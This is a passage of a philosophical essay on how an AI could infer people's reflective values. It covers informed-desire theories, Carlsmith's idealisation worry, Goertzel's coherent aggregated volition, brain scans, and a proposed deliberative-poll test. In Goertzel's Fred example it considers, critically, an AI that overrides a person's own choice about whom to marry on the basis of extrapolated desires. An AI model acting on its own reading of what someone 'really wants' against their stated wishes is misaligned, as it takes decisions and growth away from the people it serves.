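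The article also gives a more general defence, that CEV is meant only to help an AI find out what is good for Anna well enough to be useful, not to define it. Small errors are then tolerable, but this leaves open what the AI is finding out. The philosopher David Enoch raises a related problem using the example of a watch. Cleaning a watch makes sense because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If Anna's informed desires are what make something good for her, there is no independent answer that better information could help her reach, and it's unclear why anyone should prefer her informed desires to her current ones.

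Sobel, who had attacked full-information accounts, defended them on this point. He thought that someone who wants a thing because they are wrong about what it would be like doesn't, in a sense, want it. He compared the idealised chooser to a careful taster of ice cream, who cleans her palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and tries them in varying order. These precautions are sensible even though nobody knows in advance which flavour she likes best. By the same reasoning, Anna's view of quitting should count for more once she has an accurate idea of what life without cigarettes would be like. Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible, though he didn't claim to have answered the objection about first kisses.

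The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that a fully informed adviser might not care about the same things as the person she advises. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the person herself has no empathy, her adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. The adviser would have to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity from the inside, which would require changing so completely between them that she would have no stable personality left with which to prefer one.

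Norlin replies that Rosati raises difficulties for the idea of such an adviser without showing that one is impossible, and that whether people would care about an adviser's wishes is an empirical question. He also notes that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything, so they don't apply if "fully informed" means knowing as much as the person herself can know. Anna's month of reflection is an extrapolation of this modest kind. She remains recognisably herself throughout, and if she ends up wanting to quit, she will probably care that she does. But because the extrapolation is modest, her conclusion may be far from what CEV requires.

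### Who decides what counts as reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been drawn to idealised values, imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate, mirror-like machines and can't explain why in terms the present Joe would understand. The present Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or the process that created him may have gone wrong, and Carlsmith asks whether any fact determines which is true.

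Information alone doesn't seem to settle what people would want on reflection. It corrects factual mistakes, like that of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. But Anna could know everything about smoking and still be torn between pleasure and health. Carlsmith also describes a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that reliably turns its readers into egoists. Everyone who has read it will say that it improved their understanding, but an altruist who knows its effect has to decide whether reading it would be part of an ideal education or a form of brainwashing.

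Anna could choose the procedure herself, but her present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, just like her views about smoking. An idealised Anna could choose instead, but then somebody has to say how to idealise her. Requiring the idealised Anna to approve of the procedure that produced her isn't enough, since successful brainwashing would also meet this requirement.

Carlsmith considers two responses to this problem. Different procedures may lead to much the same conclusions, in which case the choice between them hardly matters, or they may agree only on some things. He doubts, for example, that any plausible idealised version of himself would want to devote his life to eating bricks. He ends up treating these idealised versions as advisers whose advice he is free to reject. A value learner could similarly extrapolate Anna's preferences in many different ways, give weight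 to the conclusions that recur, and leave the rest for her to decide. This is close to Arbital's rule about disagreement between people, applied within one person.

One reader of Carlsmith's argument added that people who are already sure of their values have more to lose by deferring to a procedure they don't understand. For example, Anna might gladly take a simulation's advice on nicotine patches but not on whether to love her sister.

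### Goertzel's alternative

Ben Goertzel thought that extrapolation was the wrong place to start. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he rewrites Yudkowsky's story about Fred and the murder of Steve. Fred now wants to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being who feels no lust. A look inside his mind shows that he is unconsciously attracted to Susie because she reminds him of his mother. Without that attraction he would be disgusted by the engagement, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning the marriage isn't part of his volition. Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of anyone who told him on such grounds what he really wanted. He uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person chooses, so Fred's volition is to marry Susie in Goertzel's version and to kill Steve in Yudkowsky's.

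The reasoning is the same in both stories, but many people who accept it for the murder will reject it for the marriage. They probably accepted it partly because they disapprove of murder. An AI could stop Fred for Steve's sake, without any theory about what Fred really wants. The marriage has no victim, so the case for interfering depends entirely on the extrapolation. A defender of CEV could answer that Yudkowsky's formula asks for people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and Fred presumably doesn't want his wishes extrapolated in a way that ends his engagement. But it matters whether this wish belongs to the present Fred or the extrapolated one, which leads back to the circularity Carlsmith described.

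Goertzel's own proposal, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), combines the goals and beliefs that people already have. It treats the two together because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs. A computer would search for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so a short description can capture it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people in the population hold.
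- Evidence supports its beliefs.

A small example shows what the criteria can and can't do. Anna, Ben and a third colleague, Carla, disagree about the smoking shelter at their office:

| | Does its smoke reach passers-by? | Should a shelter go if its smoke reaches passers-by? | Should this shelter go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ben** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
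| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Any consistent set of answers must disagree with the three colleagues at least four times in total, and Anna's, Ben's and Carla's sets each disagree exactly four times. A measurement showing that the smoke does reach passers-by would count against Carla's set, but it wouldn't help to choose between Anna's and Ben's, which differ over a value. The computer could pick the more compact of the two, but compactness would be a poor reason to take away the shelter.

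Goertzel leaves many such settings open, including how to weigh the criteria and how to average. Suppose one candidate disagrees with Carla on five points and with nobody else, while another disagrees with each of the three colleagues on two. The first has the lower total, 5 against 6, but squaring the disagreements before adding them favours the second, 12 against 25, because squaring penalises large disagreements more. Goertzel considers it an advantage to leave the settings open, since different groups could argue openly about them. He suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it out precisely.

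Goertzel also had practical reasons to distrust step-by-step reflection. In experiments, he gave a reasoning program inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The program sometimes arrived at beliefs very unlike the original ones, even when a consistent set existed close to where it had started. Goertzel admits the experiments aren't the same as CEV, but they are a reason to worry that a person who fixes each inconsistency as it comes up may drift a long way for no good reason. CAV searches for a good overall answer instead of following a path to one.

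His other objection is that working out one's own mistakes is part of being human. If Fred realizes for himself that he loves Susie in the wrong way, he has grown up a little. If an AI reaches that conclusion first and arranges his world accordingly, he loses that chance to grow up.

Goertzel thought researchers could test CAV right away with simple programs, but would need better brain scans to apply it to humanity. Scans would mainly help with the third criterion, by showing which goals and beliefs people have. Researchers would still need assumptions to tell a person's goals from their mistakes, and other evidence to tell whether the person's beliefs are true.

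CAV therefore uses people's present preferences, with some tidying. Goertzel suggests two possible changes. One is to compare candidates only with the goals people show when they are reflective, which would exclude goals they have in a rage. The other is to teach people to reflect before measuring anything. He concedes that the first change falls far short of the deep reflection CEV requires. But both have a practical advantage over extrapolation, because people do the thinking themselves.

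### When a scan contradicts what seems right

In an online discussion about inferring desires from brain data, the commenter steven0461 imagined discovering that many of his seemingly random actions had been subtly aimed at invading Moldova, perhaps because aliens had installed something like mind-control lasers in his brain. In this scenario, thinking about a conquered Moldova gives him no pleasure and he sees nothing good about it, but a brain scan might still identify the invasion as one of his goals. He asked whether, in an important sense, he doesn't care about invading Moldova, and at what point he may ignore his so-called preferences and do what is right.

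Other commenters replied that evolution, like the alien, might have given ordinary people haphazard motives that form no coherent ethical view. The answer was that even someone whose motives are partly a jumble has no obvious reason to follow a scan against everything else that seems right to them. Another participant found it odd to prefer brain data because words and behaviour aren't basic enough, and then to refine that data through reflection until it was no longer basic.

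The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a scan as an authority, but a scan can still be useful evidence. If steven0461 learned about the lasers, he would presumably want someone to switch them off, and he might never have found them by introspection. Nicotine is a bit like the lasers. If a scan traced Anna's fondness for her morning cigarette largely to relief from overnight withdrawal, she could consider that fact when reflecting on the desire. She might then disown it, or decide that the relief, together with a good cup of coffee, is pleasure enough.

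### Checking the result

A different commenter in the same discussion considered testing brain scans on a small scale, by letting people live in surroundings designed to match their scans, but then realised that there was no reliable way to judge the result. Researchers who distrust both words and behaviour couldn't count the residents' praise for the place, or their choice to stay, as evidence. More scans wouldn't help, since scans are what the experiment is testing. A rise in depression or suicide would show that something had gone wrong, but that is a very crude measure.

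In a related discussion, someone who had worked in software testing asked what to conclude if an AI said that a user secretly wanted to kill his father, and the user denied it. The AI might know him better than he knows himself, or it might have a bug. Someone replied that designers should make the AI correct on theoretical grounds and test it only where tests are possible. The tester thought this might have merit, because if designers could prove that an AI was a good scientist, they could spot-check its findings about human desires instead of confirming every one.

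An instrument can come to correct the judgments that people first used to check it. Early users checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, but today anyone who has just held ice trusts a thermometer over their hand. That trust is reasonable because thermometers agree with most sensations, with each other, and with events such as water boiling. People could have similar reason to trust brain scans if the scans agreed with people's words and choices in the cases where those are most reliable.

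Reliable cases are hard to find for considered preferences. One option is to explain a result to the person and ask whether they accept it. If Anna hears that her scan suggests she enjoys only the first cigarette of the day, she can compare this with her memories and may agree. But people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes an essay on self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out what they want by looking at their own behaviour, and sometimes infer dispositions that weren't there before. An official-looking brain scan could easily lead people to infer preferences they didn't have before.

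Researchers could measure this by showing some people a stranger's results. Suppose people accept 80% of their own results but also 60% of a stranger's. If half of the results shown are people's own, then only 57% of the accepted ones are, which is little better than chance. Acceptance would be much stronger evidence that a result was the person's own if people accepted only 10% of strangers' results.

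Later regret is another possible check, and the repudiation markets described earlier depend on it. By then people have lived with their decision, but usually with only one of the options, and they may have adapted to it. Regret can also be evidence that reflection made a choice worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had people choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to think about their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The people asked for reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers suggest that people thinking about their reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words, such as a joke in the picture, even if those features have little to do with how much they like the poster.

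If regret is the right check, a few minutes of thinking about reasons moved these people away from what they wanted. A month of reflection might avoid the problem, since Anna could notice that her reasons didn't match how she felt from one day to the next. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that explaining an answer more always makes it more considered.

### Polls taken before and after discussion

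Deliberative polls have the great advantage that participants do some of the reflecting themselves. The political scientist James Fishkin started developing them in the late 1980s and ran the first in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together, often for a weekend. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and then retake the survey. A control group can show how much opinions would have changed without the deliberation.

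A national poll in 2023 covered reforms to American democracy, including the Supreme Court and access to voting. NORC, a research organisation that helped to run the poll, reports in *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* that support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65% after discussion, and support for automatic registration from 48% to 56%. Afterwards, 91% of participants agreed that anyone who wants to vote should be allowed to. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* describes many significant shifts towards agreement between the parties.

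A 20-point rise is large enough that a survey taken before the discussion would have been a poor guide to what people thought after it. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. Support would rise by 20 points if 20% of people changed from no to yes, but also if 30% changed to yes and 10% changed to no. An AI serving individuals would need to know which of them had changed their minds.

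People might also change their answers to fit in with their group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which is some reassurance, although the results differed depending on how argument quality was measured. Some effects of a weekend of deliberation can last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, followed up participants in a 2019 poll about a year later and found that they voted differently from a control group.

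A deliberative poll still requires the choices involved in extrapolation. The organisers make them when they write the briefing, pick the experts, assign people to groups and decide when to end the discussion. But other people can inspect these choices and repeat the poll with different ones. The result is an imperfect example of a considered preference, which scans and markets could try to predict.

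### A test for scans and markets

Recent polls suggest a workable size for such a test. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes a weekend in Philadelphia at which 175 registered voters gave their opinions on 65 proposals before and after discussion. The lab's October 2025 poll on AI regulation, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, had 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, along with control groups. A test could divide 65 proposals between two weekends:

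1. Before each weekend, researchers survey 400 randomly chosen people. They also ask how sure people are of each answer and how they expect to answer after discussion.
2. They scan 50 of the future participants as they read the proposals, before anyone sees the briefing, and repeat the scans on another day to check that the results are stable.
3. They invite 300 people, including those 50, to the discussion. The other 100 are the control group and simply answer the survey twice.
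4. The first weekend covers 40 proposals. Researchers use its results to fit two models that predict people's answers after discussion, one from the survey alone and the other from the survey and the scans.
5. The second weekend covers the other 25 proposals with new people. Traders receive the first weekend's results, the new survey answers and the briefing, and bet on how many participants will support each proposal afterwards.
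6. The market closes before the discussion begins. Participants can't trade or see the prices, so the prices can't influence their answers.

Scanning 100 people in two one-hour sessions each would cost $100,000 at $500 an hour. Using new people and new proposals for the second weekend prevents an error Smith and colleagues made at first, when their model could learn to recognise individual snacks.

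The survey has to be a serious competitor. The following table uses the two results from the 2023 poll with invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Online registration (result: 65%) | Automatic registration (result: 56%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same as before discussion** | 45% | 48% | 232 |
| **Model using survey answers** | 57% | 54% | 34 |
| **Market** | 60% | 50% | 30.5 |

The market does much better than a forecast of no change but hardly better than the survey model. With 300 participants, chance differences in who took part could easily move a result near 50% by three points, so a gap this small would mean little even over 25 proposals. Researchers should also ask the traders to write down their forecasts, because Dana and colleagues found that such reports can match or beat market prices. If the written forecasts did as well, that would suggest the market's accuracy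 came from the traders' knowledge and not from the betting.

The market has a good chance of beating a simple survey model, because traders can read the briefing and guess which arguments will change people's minds. Scans taken beforehand contain no information about those arguments. The quick emotional responses that Genevsky and colleagues based their forecasts on may also not last through a discussion. Scans might do better at identifying which individuals are wavering, if a person's brain responds differently to a proposal they are unsure about, but they would still have to do this better than simply asking people how sure they are.

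Success would show only that a method could predict the effects of one kind of weekend. Researchers could find out how much those effects depend on the organisers' choices by running several discussions of the same proposals with different briefings, groups and orders of topics. This would be expensive with human moderators, but *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the same effects online. If support for a proposal were near 60% every time, that figure would be a reasonable estimate of what people think after discussion. If it ranged from 35% to 70%, there would be no single answer about what people want on reflection, even if a market predicted each result perfectly.

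The test would also not show whether a model can predict the results of longer reflection. A model that predicts how opinions change in two days might fail for changes that take years, and nobody could check it on extrapolations that the participants wouldn't understand. Voter registration is also easier than Anna's smoking in one respect, because participants don't crave either answer. Predicting her considered preference would require a similar experiment with smokers who spent a month on the question and then lived with their decision.
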